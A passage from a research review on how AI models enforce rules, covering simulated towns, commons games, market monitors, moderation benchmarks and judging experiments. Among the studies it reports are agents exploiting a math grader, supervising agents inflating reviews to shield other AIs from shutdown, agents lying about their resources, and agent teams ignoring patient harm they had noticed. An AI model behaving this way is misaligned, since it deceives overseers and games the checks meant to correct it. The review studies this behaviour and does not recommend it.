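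GPT-5-mini had its worst results under the communist structure, and Claude had its worst under the federal one. If that difference is real, the best structure depends on the model, and the results favor the claim that both matter over the claim that structure outweighs the model.

Corruption is also different from leniency. The study measures whether officials abuse their own power, and a corrupt official may punish opponents too harshly as well as let friends off. One of the 14 kinds of abuse that the judge looked for was selective enforcement, defined as applying rules inconsistently to reward allies or punish opponents. Results for selective enforcement would bear directly on under-enforcement, but the published results combine it with other kinds of abuse.

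### A town without crime

*Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, made a stronger claim about models in power by describing five simulated towns as each "governed by" a different AI. It contrasted Claude's peaceful democracy with Grok's town, which had 183 crimes and went extinct within four days. A reader could easily conclude that Claude had kept order and Grok had failed to.

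*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five towns, each with ten agents who could talk, trade, vote and commit crimes for 15 days. Four towns each ran on a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth had a mixture. In Claude's town, nobody committed a crime and all ten agents survived. They cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98 percent of the votes were in favour.

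No agent in these towns had the job of punishing criminals. An agent could go to the police station and file a complaint, but this only created a record. Claude's town was peaceful because its agents did not steal, punch or burn buildings, so it says very little about how they would have treated someone who did. (A later re-implementation added working sanctions.)

The agents could vote on proposals, and one with 70 percent support could change the rules, sanction a particular agent or remove that agent from the town. On the first day, Claude's agents passed an "inaction tax" that would take credits from agents who did nothing. They were therefore willing to pass a penalty, though Akkil and colleagues do not report how often anyone paid it.

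Gemini's town had far more wrongdoing, with 683 crimes by Angelo's count. It started and ended with ten agents and added none, so its voters never removed anybody. They may have been lenient, or they may have chosen milder penalties, since removal is an extreme one. To calculate a sanction rate, a researcher would have to match the crimes with the penalties that followed.

Claude approved 98 percent of proposals, and Akkil and colleagues treat any rate above 85 percent as a sign that voters may be approving proposals without much scrutiny. Such voters might support a harsh punishment as readily as a pardon, depending on who proposed it and how. The high approval rate is therefore not a sign of leniency, since voters who agree this readily could make enforcement too harsh as well as too lenient.

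The count of zero crimes also leaves out lying, which the town's rules prohibited. Akkil and colleagues compared what agents said with records of their credits and found 18 cases, the most in any town, in which Claude's agents falsely claimed to have no credits left, usually while asking others for help. The paper does not report whether the other agents noticed or penalised these lies.

One episode in the mixed town comes closer to enforcement. An agent running on Gemini twice burned down the public library and the home of Kade, an agent running on Claude. Kade threatened the arsonist and then stole from it twice. Kade had committed no crimes in Claude's own town, where nobody gave it a reason to retaliate. The same model illegally punished a wrongdoer when its neighbours were violent and the official channels offered no quick remedy. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how much a model's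 record can depend on the agents around it.

The comparison between towns is also rough. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and found the same broad outcomes, but their detailed figures come from one run per town. Because the simulations were long, they used cheaper models instead of each company's best.

### Leaders who take and leaders who propose

Two studies of shared resources seem to conflict on whether leaders help. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) uses a simulation called SovSim, in which four agents draw on a pool that starts at $120. After each round, the remaining money doubles, up to a maximum of $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool is gone. When all four agents had equal power, most of the eleven models sustained the pool. Borah then let one agent move last, after seeing what the others had taken. This agent was either a "boss", who could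 take up to $30 per round like everyone else, or a "king", who could take everything that was left.

The share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds was 34.5 percent lower with a boss than with equal power, and 72.7 percent lower with a king. It was 87.3 percent lower when the king could also lie to the others about the size of the pool.

Taking the whole pool was against the king's own interest. An agent's payoff each round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves behind. Suppose three peasants take $15 each, leaving $75. A king who also takes $15 earns 5 + 15 = 20 points, and the pool returns to $120. A king who takes all $75 earns 25 points and ends the game. In the first round, that gains the king five points but gives up 220 over the next 11 rounds. The models could apparently follow this reasoning, because the six that Borah tested chose the better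 long-term strategy in 92 to 96 percent of separate quiz questions.

Some models' results depended heavily on the leader's exact powers. GPT-5 sustained the pool in every run as a boss and in none as a king, although the main difference between the roles was the $30 limit. GPT-4o sustained it in every run in both roles, but in three of five runs when the king could lie. As king, GPT-4o took about 30 percent of what the others had left, compared with 96 percent for GPT-4o-mini.

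GPT-4o's restraint as king suggests another explanation for its restraint as manager. When it took little as king, it was not sparing wrongdoers, because the peasants had done nothing wrong. Perhaps GPT-4o tends to leave power unused, whether to punish others or to enrich itself. That tendency, rather than sympathy for offenders, would then explain its weak enforcement. But this explanation does not fit its behavior as an outsider, when it readily paid to punish.

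*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) reports the more favourable result. Its agents also harvest a shared resource, but the leader's main power is to propose a plan for the group. The leader sees how much each agent harvested and writes a report for the others, but it may lie in that report. Averaged over GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4 percent more in total than groups without leaders, and their resource lasted 128.6 percent longer.

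Much of this benefit depended on the leader's character, which the researchers assigned. Some candidates had instructions to care about the group and others to compete with it. The detailed results for eight GPT-4o agents, with instructions to be honest, show how much this mattered:

| Leadership | Total harvest | Runs in which the resource lasted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 0% |
| Elected, average | 179 | 63% |
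| Permanent, cares about the group | 221 | 90% |
| Permanent, competitive | 101 | 0% |

A permanent leader who cared about the group did better than elected leaders on average, and a competitive permanent leader did worse than no leader. Elections helped mainly because the agents usually voted for candidates who favoured the group, which reduced the risk of having a bad leader.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Borah's leaders have a privileged right to take from the pool, while Faulkner and colleagues' leaders have a platform. GPT-4o, the only model in both studies, did not cause the collapses that Borah found under ordinary bosses and kings. GPT-4o groups without a leader always sustained Borah's pool and never sustained Faulkner and colleagues' resource, so adding a leader could not raise survival in Borah's study or lower it in the other.

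The leader cannot fine anyone in either study. In Faulkner and colleagues' version, agents can criticise anyone who harvests too much. The criticised agent may lose influence or votes, but it keeps its whole harvest. The studies show that the design of an office can change how the same model acts in that office. They do not show whether a leader with the power to punish would have used it.

### What this view has to concede

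The differences between Claude, Grok and GPT-4o show that models do not all enforce rules alike, but models could still usually be too lenient or usually too harsh. For example, six managers could all punish less than a standard requires, some by a little and others by a lot.

Defenders of this view can accept the best evidence for leniency and attribute it to the agents' roles. Claudius gave way to customers who could plead with it, and Luna overlooked lateness after it lost the handbook. But if companies mostly put models in roles like these, leniency could be common in practice without being a general trait, and the distinction would matter little to a shop owner.

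All four models in *Outraged AI* were harsher than people under its main instructions. An anonymous offender and a single heavy penalty may therefore make many models strict. Companies also train their models in similar ways, so switching suppliers may change an enforcer's behavior less than the differences between these six managers suggest.

The claim that enforcement "depends" fits any result unless its defenders say beforehand what it depends on. They could do this with GPT-4o, which loses income to free-riders when it is the manager, as a victim does. If being a victim explains its restraint, a GPT-4o manager with no share in the pool should punish about as often as GPT-4o did as an outsider. If it still held back when faced with real free-riders, being a victim could not be the explanation.

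## Whether models miss violations or choose not to act on them

Unlike the manager in the workplace game, a moderator or market monitor first has to work out whether anyone broke a rule. A low sanction rate in these jobs may therefore mean the model missed the violations, or recognised them and did nothing.

The view that models are too lenient with wrongdoers depends on models recognising violations and choosing not to act. Training on human approval might make a model unwilling to punish, but it would not obviously make the model misread a trading record. The opposing view, that models are too punitive, has a similar problem, because a model that bans innocent people may be confused instead.

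The rate of wrongful sanctions can help distinguish missed violations from reluctance to act. A model that can't tell violations from innocent conduct will both miss violations and punish the innocent, while a reluctant model will miss many violations but rarely punish the innocent. This pattern doesn't settle the question, because a model that is willing to punish but requires strong evidence would also produce it.

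### Monitoring a simulated stock market

In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked models to monitor a simulated stock market for manipulation. The model saw one marked trade and up to four trades on either side of it, with the times, accounts, quantities, prices and any cancellations. It had to decide whether the marked trade belonged to one of five schemes, such as spoofing, in which a trader places large orders and cancels them before they go through. The test had 900 marked trades, half of them manipulative.

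The four models were far newer than those in most of the economic games. Luo and colleagues compared them with a fixed-rule detector and with a logistic regression (a simple statistical model) trained on 900 other labelled trades. In the table, recall is the share of manipulative trades that the monitor flagged, precision is the share of its flags that were correct, and F1 combines the two.

| Monitor | Recall | Precision | F1 | Innocent trades flagged (estimate) |
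|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 70.9% | 62.6% | 60.6% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76.7% | 61.6% | 62.4% | 48% |
| Claude Fable | 75.3% | 75.1% | 70.0% | 25% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.7% | 59.5% | 70.9% | 62% |
| Fixed rules | 72.2% | 79.7% | 70.0% | 18% |
| Logistic regression | 90.4% | 90.4% | 89.2% | 10% |

The last column is calculated from the others. Kimi flagged about 92 of every 100 manipulative trades. If those made up 59.5 percent of its flags, then out of 100 manipulative and 100 innocent trades it flagged about 154, about 62 of them innocent. The estimates are rough because the published figures are averages over 45 groups of trades.

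These monitors were willing to accuse traders. Astra missed 29 percent of the manipulative trades but also flagged about 40 percent of the innocent ones, which suggests poor detection. This problem is hard to see in F1 scores, because a monitor that flagged every trade would score 66.7 percent, more than Astra or DeepSeek. In one case, the marked trade was a purchase of 29 shares, while a different account nearby was repeatedly buying and selling 300. Kimi and DeepSeek flagged the 29-share purchase anyway.

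The models also relied on account names. The table shows results with neutral names, but Luo and colleagues also ran the test with names that revealed the accounts' roles. Switching to neutral names lowered F1 by 8.0 percentage points for Astra, 10.1 for Kimi, 13.5 for Claude and 18.1 for DeepSeek, although the trades were the same. Real manipulators have no reason to choose names that reveal their roles, so the neutral version better indicates how a monitor would perform in practice.

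Logistic regression did much better with the same visible trades, so the trades contained enough information to catch most of the manipulation. But it had learned from labelled examples, while the language models had only a short description of each scheme. Some labels also depended on facts that the descriptions left out, such as where a trading period ended. The language models may therefore have needed examples more than clearer evidence. When Luo and colleagues added 17 numerical summaries of the visible trades, Claude's F1 fell by 3.5 points and the other models' F1 showed no clear change.

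### Approving forbidden orders

A second test by Luo and colleagues produced the opposite pattern of errors. They showed the same four models 256 orders from an AI trader. The simulated exchange had rejected half of these orders, either for breaking a market rule or because the trader lacked the cash or shares. The monitors had to say whether each order should go through. The table shows how often they approved an order that the exchange had rejected:

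| Monitor | Rules and order only | With the trader's explanation | With the explanation and an instruction to check it | With the explanation and the exchange's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.9% | 14.8% | 12.9% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5% | 18.3% | 15.7% | 14.2% |
| Claude Fable | 6.2% | 14.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.3% | 17.6% | 17.0% | 0.9% |

The monitors almost never blocked a permitted order, so their errors alone make them look lenient. The last column suggests that most of them had missed the violations. Astra, Claude and Kimi almost never approved a forbidden order once they knew the exchange had rejected it. This isn't conclusive, because a model that tends to agree would also have followed the exchange. DeepSeek still approved 14.2 percent of these orders. It might have been reluctant to block them, or it might have misunderstood the question.

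Claude approved 19 of the 128 forbidden orders after reading the trader's explanation, up from eight without it. When told to check the order and the explanation against the trader's cash, holdings and limits, it approved two. Claude had apparently accepted some of the trader's claims without checking them. The effects on the other three models were too small or uncertain to interpret.

Luo and colleagues warn that a monitor may repeat a convincing explanation while overlooking a breach of a price limit. However, their example of a model breaking a rule it had cited involves a trader, not a monitor. That trader, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote that a stock had risen 15.4 percent, beyond the 10 percent limit, then tried to sell at that price and claimed to be following every rule. The monitors approved none of the orders that the exchange had rejected for breaching a price limit. Their mistaken approvals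 all involved cash, holdings or the limit on a trader's total exposure, which generally take more calculation to check.

### Applying a community's own rules

Moderators of online communities have a harder task, because the rules vary by community. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) reports results on PluRule, a collection of paired Reddit comments. In each pair, one comment broke one of its community's rules and the other counts as compliant. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on a low reasoning setting, identified the broken rule in 40.1 percent of the violating comments and cleared 68.1 percent of the compliant ones.

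GPT-5.2 therefore missed or misclassified about 60 percent of violations and wrongly flagged about 32 percent of innocent comments. Its accuracy was about 54 percent, compared with 50 percent for clearing every comment. This is mainly a failure of detection, because a moderator who was merely lenient would not have flagged so many innocent comments.

Models may still misjudge violations when they have the written rules. *Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT on comments from 97 Reddit communities. ChatGPT had an F1 of 0.70 when it knew only the community's name and 0.68 when it also had the official rules. A much smaller model trained on each community's past decisions scored 0.81. These scores don't separate missed violations from wrongful removals, but they suggest that moderators apply standards missing from the written rules. In a fantasy football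 community, the rules raised ChatGPT's score from 0.32 to 0.48, still far below the trained model's 0.82.

Mazzoni and Failla showed similar past cases to two models, Jev and Laya, that return a choice or a probability instead of written text. Jev generally became better at choosing the right rule. Laya often changed how many comments it flagged without becoming better at telling violations from innocent comments. An enforcer can therefore sanction more often without getting better at detecting violations.

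Human moderators sometimes disagree about whether to remove a comment. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 Reddit communities and found conflicting decisions in about one case in seven. They then gave six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash, each community's description and rules, and asked them whether to remove or approve a comment. The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on cases that human moderators had decided without dispute and 0.51, about what guessing would achieve, on cases where they had disagreed. A missed violation in a disputed case may be a reasonable use of discretion.

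The models in these moderation studies did not clearly err towards leniency. In disputed cases, Llama 70B agreed with removals slightly more often than with approvals. The models in *MoMoE* (2025), which learned from past moderation data, caught roughly 66 to 81 percent of violating comments but flagged more comments in total than actually broke a rule.

A model can also notice the relevant facts and still fail to judge them a violation. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) tested this with 2,166 cases that combined images and text. The models could partly identify the evidence that mattered under a platform's policy, but they often failed to combine it into a decision that the policy supported. Giving them explicit rules or prompting them to reason did not consistently fix this. Such a model might describe the offending detail in its explanation and then clear the post, which a reader could mistake for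 deliberate leniency.

### Agents that saw a problem

Missed violations cannot explain every failure to act. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to meet both targets. Either one agent did the work alone, or a project manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. All the agents ran on Claude models.

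The teams' programs usually caught fewer sepsis cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and only one to five for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues used a model to read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. They then calculated how much of the average gap remained after accounting for each behaviour:

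| Behaviour taken into account | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 24.1 points |
| Testing | 18.4 points |
| Testing and noticing harm | 16.8 points |
| Testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it | 3.9 points |

More than half of the gap disappears only at the last step, so the teams seem to have failed mainly by not acting after someone had noticed the harm. Agents ignored the problem, explained it away or treated it as somebody else's job. The model that labelled the transcripts knew how well each program had performed, which may have biased its labels. It may have recognised attempted fixes more readily in successful runs, although it had to support its labels with quotations.

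Asking the agents to review each other's work did not reliably help. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26.4 percentage points, about as much as replacing the team with a single agent. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification helped most reliably. Teams also tended to neglect safety problems in a second task, which was to build a news recommender, but this neglect consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

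Nobody had broken a rule or faced punishment, so the teams' inaction was not mercy. The agents mostly kept to their assigned tasks, which Srinivasan and colleagues say can be sensible. An agent that comes across wrongdoing outside its job might leave it alone for the same reason. But a moderator or manager already has the responsibility that the safety lead was given, so this result is not a reason to expect leniency from models in enforcement roles.

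Google DeepMind's study of cheating agents shows that a low rate of reporting can be misleading. Clark writes in *Import AI 472* that 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems under instructions that forbade cheating. After they had solved 37, one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. The exploit spread over the next 27 minutes, and the agents used it to get credit for the other 34.

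Most of the agents, 62 percent, never noticed the cheating. Of the 38 that did, 24 refused to cheat and raised the alarm, and 14 used the exploit, five of them after hesitating at first. Only 24 percent of all agents objected, but this is poor evidence of widespread indifference, because nearly two thirds of those that knew opposed the cheating. The agents that cheated stood to gain from it, and this was a single run, so their behaviour is weak evidence of sympathy for other cheats.

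The agents that objected had no means of removing fraudulent proofs or penalising whoever had submitted them, and nobody was watching the channel for complaints. One demanded that the organisers take away the cheats' credit and reopen the problems. Counting only sanctions would have made that agent look as lenient as those that noticed nothing.

Research described in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) suggests that agents supervising other agents may give them inflated reviews if a poor review could lead to a shutdown. This is the result that most resembles reluctance to act. Poor performance is not a violation, but the finding raises the possibility that a model's stated judgment depends partly on what will happen to whoever it is judging.

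### False reports

Agents can also accuse the innocent deliberately. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents report one another in three simulations, where they marketed products on social media, competed as chatbots for users, or fished in a shared lake. Half of the agents were copies of Qwen3-Next-80B further trained on harmful material, such as bad medical advice and insecure code. The other half had trained on good advice and secure code. In the simplest version, a single report removed its target from the simulation.

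The badly trained agents' reports were mostly accurate in the fishing simulation, but a much larger share were false in the marketing and chatbot simulations, where good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. Ye and Steinhardt explain the difference by what the agents stood to gain. A marketer gains from removing any rival, whether or not the rival has broken a rule, but a fishing crew gains most from removing those who overfish. Agents given more of the harmful training made more false reports, while adding competitors made no clear difference.

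A large number of reports is therefore poor evidence that an agent cares about the rules. Ye and Steinhardt may also have counted some correct reports as false, because they used GPT-5 mini to decide who had broken a rule. A comparison with a stronger model showed that GPT-5 mini tended to miss violations.

Even well-trained agents sometimes filed false reports by mistake, so a good system has to distinguish errors from abuse. One version removed any agent whose report failed a check by a small model. In the chatbot simulation with badly trained agents, this did worse than removing agents at random. Ye and Steinhardt's most dependable version gave each agent a reputation of

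(2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f)),

where v is the number of its reports that the check confirmed, f is the number that it rejected, and k sets how heavily rejected reports count. A new agent starts at 0.67, just enough for its report to trigger a check. If k is 3, one rejected report lowers its reputation to 0.33 and a second lowers it to 0.17, so its later reports need support from other agents before they trigger a check. This version came first or second in 11 of 12 tests.

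### An experiment to separate the explanations

The evidence that models miss violations is stronger than the evidence that they are reluctant to act on them. ReguSim and the Reddit studies gave models work that an enforcer would do, and the models often could not tell who had broken a rule. The studies in which agents noticed a problem but did not act on it did not ask them to punish a wrongdoer. These results don't rule out reluctance, because in most of the detection tests the model's answer did not lead to a penalty.

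A better experiment would test separate copies of one model on three versions of the same cases. At the refund desk, the first copy would examine the evidence and say only whether the customer had lied about wearing the item, with nothing depending on its answer. The second would see the same evidence and decide whether to suspend the customer's right to return goods. The third would face the same decision with the same evidence, but would also have a reliable inspector's finding.

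If the second copy suspended few of the guilty customers and the third suspended nearly all of them, the model's main problem would be detecting lies. If the first copy recognised most of the lies and the third still suspended few customers, the model would be reluctant to act. The test would also need innocent customers, whom the inspector clears, to expose a model that suspends everyone. Separate copies matter because stating a verdict could change the later decision, much as a question about feelings changed how often models punished in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

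The penalty should also vary, from a warning to a permanent ban, because reluctance to punish can look like poor detection. A model that avoids harsh outcomes may report that the evidence is insufficient. If it found fewer customers guilty as the penalty increased, with the same evidence, poor detection could not be the whole explanation. The instructions would need to set the same standard of proof for every penalty, since an enforcer free to choose its own standard may have good reason to require more evidence for a ban than for a warning.

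## Whether appeals and sympathy change the verdict

If sycophancy makes models reluctant to punish, the same violation should bring a more lenient verdict when the wrongdoer talks to the model directly, pleads with it or seems likeable. To test this at the refund desk, a researcher could keep the stained jacket and the false description the same and change only whether the customer or a colleague reports them. Other versions could add an apology or mention that the customer volunteers at a hospice. Unless the shop's rule makes allowances for such things, a lower sanction rate in these versions would be under-enforcement.

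The results of these experiments seem to conflict. Models are very gentle with people who ask for advice about their own bad behaviour, but when models play judges, sympathy for the defendant mostly doesn't affect their verdicts.

### Advice for people in the wrong

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The first test used 2,000 posts in which the forum had found the poster at fault, and compared each model's reply with the top-voted human comment. On average, the models were 50 percentage points more likely than people to comfort the poster, for example by calling their feelings understandable. They were also 57 points more likely to hedge and 34 points more likely to accept the poster's framing of the conflict.

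A model can comfort someone and still tell them they were wrong, so the second test required a verdict. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts in which the forum had sided with the author and used GPT-4o to retell each story from the other person's side. The models then labeled each narrator as at fault or not at fault, without explanation. On average, they found neither narrator at fault in 48 percent of pairs.

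| Model | Comforting wrongdoers, compared with people | Hedging, compared with people | Cleared both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +76 points | +87 points | 40% |
| GPT-5 | +45 points | +25 points | 22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +45 points | +57 points | 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −1 point | +31 points | 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +51 points | +44 points | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +43 points | +28 points | 65% |

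A comforting tone is a poor guide to the verdict, so a refund agent that sounds sympathetic may still refuse the refund. DeepSeek-V3 comforted wrongdoers about as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but cleared both sides more than four times as often.

Clearing both sides could also have causes other than flattery. A model that ignored the posts and answered "not at fault" 70 percent of the time would be equally lenient with every speaker, and it would clear both sides in 49 percent of pairs, close to the average. The retold stories may have left out or softened some of what the narrator did, in which case the model was judging different facts.

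### When someone else tells the story

Cheng and colleagues rewrote the posts in the third person to see how much depends on the wrongdoer being the speaker. The models became less comforting, but their verdicts hardly changed. GPT-4o's lead over people in offering comfort fell from 76 to 32 points, though it still cleared both sides in 35 percent of pairs, down from 40. Llama 3.3 70B's share rose from 67 to 68 percent.

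Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, found a much larger effect with seven models and 200 posts from the same forum. They first asked each model to comment on the narrator's actions as if the narrator were somebody else, then sent the same post as an ordinary message from a user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the narrator at fault in 94 percent of posts in the first version, but withheld 27.7 percent of those criticisms when the narrator was the user. GPT-5 withheld 40.6 percent and Llama 3.3 withheld 46.3 percent. Models much more rarely criticized the narrator only when the narrator was the user, and Claude never did.

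Cheng and colleagues required the model to give a verdict in both versions of their experiment. Li and colleagues asked for an evaluation only when the narrator was a third party, so the model may have criticized less in the other version partly because it wasn't asked to judge. An enforcer normally has to record a decision, so the smaller effect is probably the better guide to its verdicts.

Li and colleagues also told the models how the user had been feeling lately. The share of criticism the models withheld rose by an average of 12.9 percentage points when the user was lonely, 10.3 when the user was distressed and 7.8 when the user was joyful. A happy user has no special claim to sympathy, so much of the effect may come from making the conversation personal. Claude was more sensitive to distress when users described it themselves than when the system's instructions mentioned it.

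This gentleness could affect what wrongdoers do next. *ELEPHANT* cites *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which found that people whose actions a model had endorsed were less likely to take responsibility and apologise. The study included a live experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. An enforcer that imposes the right sanction but assures the offender that they did nothing wrong could similarly make the offender less likely to take responsibility, weakening the sanction's effect.

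Training on human approval may explain only part of the gentleness. In paired answers to requests for advice, Cheng and colleagues found that 38 percent of the preferred answers comforted the user, compared with 33 percent of the rejected ones, a small difference that training can amplify. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) repeated the *ELEPHANT* tests at successive stages of training. SmolLM3, a small 3-billion-parameter model, comforted 4.7 percent of wrongdoers midway through its training and 62 percent after it had learned to imitate example answers, which comes before training on preferences. Those examples may have been sycophantic, so human approval could still be the original source.

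### A war crimes appeal

Models that judge a case from documents behave differently. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Spamann and Klöhn. The defendant had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and a court had convicted him of aiding its crimes. The legal question was whether his help had to be "specifically directed" at the crimes.

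The experiment used four versions of the case, varying the precedent and the defendant's conduct. The precedent (an earlier ruling on the same question) supported either upholding the conviction or reversing it. The defendant either regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. His later conduct had no bearing on the legal question.

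GPT-4o decided each version 25 times. When the precedent supported the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs for the sympathetic defendant and in 24 for the unsympathetic one. The human judges upheld it about 40 percent of the time for the sympathetic defendant and every time for the unsympathetic one. Over all four versions, the judges were an estimated 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the unsympathetic defendant's conviction. GPT-4o was about 6 points less likely to uphold it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4o followed the precedent, while the judges showed no significant tendency to do so.

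Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o more sympathetic by telling it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account, but this did not work. GPT-4o often mentioned the defendant's work for reconciliation and then dismissed it as irrelevant. Sympathy made a significant difference only when GPT-4o evaluated the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. Posner and Saran say this result is closer to how the human judges behaved, but they also report that GPT-4o agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, the opposite of what the judges did.

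Results for other models are less uniform. Posner and Saran ran four models that could read the full documents, each at two randomness settings. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant at both settings, and GPT-4.1 did so at one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher towards him at one setting, and Gemini 3 Pro, the newest of the four, showed no effect at either.

GPT-4o received only summaries of the precedent and the trial judgment, because the originals were too long for it. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries removed subtle cues that newer models could detect. This is doubtful because, by their own account, those cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. Differences between the models are a simpler explanation.

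In a follow-up experiment, law students, like GPT-4o, followed the precedent and ignored sympathy. Posner and Saran take this similarity as a sign that GPT-4o is a worse judge than the professionals, who can depart from a rule when it leads to a bad result. But it was the human judges who under-enforced the law, by sparing a defendant for a reason the law did not recognise.

### Defendants who plead

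The defendant in *Judge AI* never addresses the court. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) tested pleading more directly, using 500 invented American criminal cases and 20 models. The models played jurors with varying political views and decided each case with and without a statement by the defendant. The statements were about 15 sentences long and expressed remorse, asked for sympathy, justified the act or combined these.

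Most verdicts stayed the same after the models heard the defendant, from 68 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 86 percent for GPT-4o Mini. On average, 15 of the 20 models became harsher. Claude Opus 4.6 chose a lighter verdict in 7.9 percent of cases and a heavier one in 13.7 percent. Gemini 3 Flash moved furthest towards leniency, with lighter verdicts in 15.0 percent of cases and heavier ones in 5.3 percent, but its average verdict fell by only about half a point on a 15-point severity scale.

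These results count against the idea that a plea reliably softens a model's verdict. But the statements contained more than pleas. In one example, a woman on trial for stabbing her partner says that he came at her with a bottle and that she reacted in the moment, which supports a claim of self-defence but also admits the stabbing. A model that became harsher may have been responding to the admission. The models were also imitating jurors with assigned backgrounds, so their verdicts partly reflect predictions of how such people would decide.

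### Victims, prestige and other irrelevant facts

An enforcer can also sympathize with the victim, which would tend to make it stricter. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, gave five models a story about a student who lends her iPad to a classmate. When the classmate broke it, the models rated the student's moral character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale, although she had done nothing differently. In an earlier experiment, people's ratings were 0.5 points higher.

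The same study tested the halo effect, in which one attractive quality improves people's opinion of everything else about someone. Prestige mostly didn't lead to lighter penalties. In a discrimination case, the models ordered a prestigious company to pay about 1.6 to 3 times as much as an ordinary one. DeepSeek V3.1 sentenced a doctor who stole from patients to about a year more than a receptionist who did the same. Three other models gave the two similar sentences, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answers.

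Liu collected about ten answers per version, and they varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million, so a few extreme answers could account for much of the difference between companies. A prestigious company may also seem richer, so a model might reasonably think a larger award is needed to deter it.

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) used far more data. They took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one legally irrelevant detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or whether the court broadcast the trial, producing 177,100 versions of the facts across 65 characteristics. At the least random setting, changing a detail altered the model's sentence in more than 15 percent of cases on average. Some of this is noise, because a model can give different answers to the same question. But 14 of the 15 models tested at that setting showed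 more consistent biases than chance would explain.

When the defendant's sex affected a model's sentences, women generally received shorter ones. Rural household registration tended to lengthen sentences when it had an effect. Research on human courts has found both patterns. Sycophancy is an unlikely cause of such leniency toward one group, because a defendant who appears only in a file cannot reward the model with approval. The models may have learned these biases from court records and other text.

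The models were also far too severe overall. Their sentences differed from the real ones by an average of about 65 months, or 219 percent. A sentence can be too short by at most 100 percent, so an average this high means that some were much too long. Short real sentences inflate the figure, since giving four years instead of one is a 300 percent error. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not use extended reasoning, but newer ones were not significantly less biased.

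### Answering a wrongdoer and judging a file

Most of the apparent conflict between these results disappears once we separate advising from judging. An adviser answers the wrongdoer, usually after hearing only that person's account and often without a written rule. A judge reads a file that includes the rule and both sides' arguments, then gives a decision to someone other than the defendant. An adviser's job can include being gentle, but a judge should not let gentleness affect the verdict.

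The way a opposing answer is presented can affect a model's verdict even when the content is the same. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and then showed them a conflicting answer from another model. The models were more likely to adopt that answer when it came as a user's reply to their own than when they compared the two side by side. Casual objections also persuaded them more than formal ones, even when the user gave little or no reason. The study used quiz questions rather than accusations, but its results suggest why the same model could yield more easily as an adviser than as a judge.

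Persuasion can still sway a model that judges only from a written file. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) reports that models grading written solutions gave flawed ones higher scores when the text included persuasive language. An evaluator may also soften its judgment when the person it has judged replies. In *When AI reviews science* (2026), an AI referee criticised scientific papers and then received a confident rebuttal with no new evidence. It raised its score for 81 percent of the papers and lowered none.

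A governing agent with constituents acts as both judge and adviser. A moderator works like a judge when it removes a post, but it has to answer the wrongdoer when they appeal. A refund agent is in the adviser's position from the first message, much like the shopkeeper in Project Vend, and a manager may hear from the same workers every day. Unlike most advisers, all three must apply a rule and record a decision. Sycophancy is therefore most likely to affect their decisions when someone appeals or asks for an exception.

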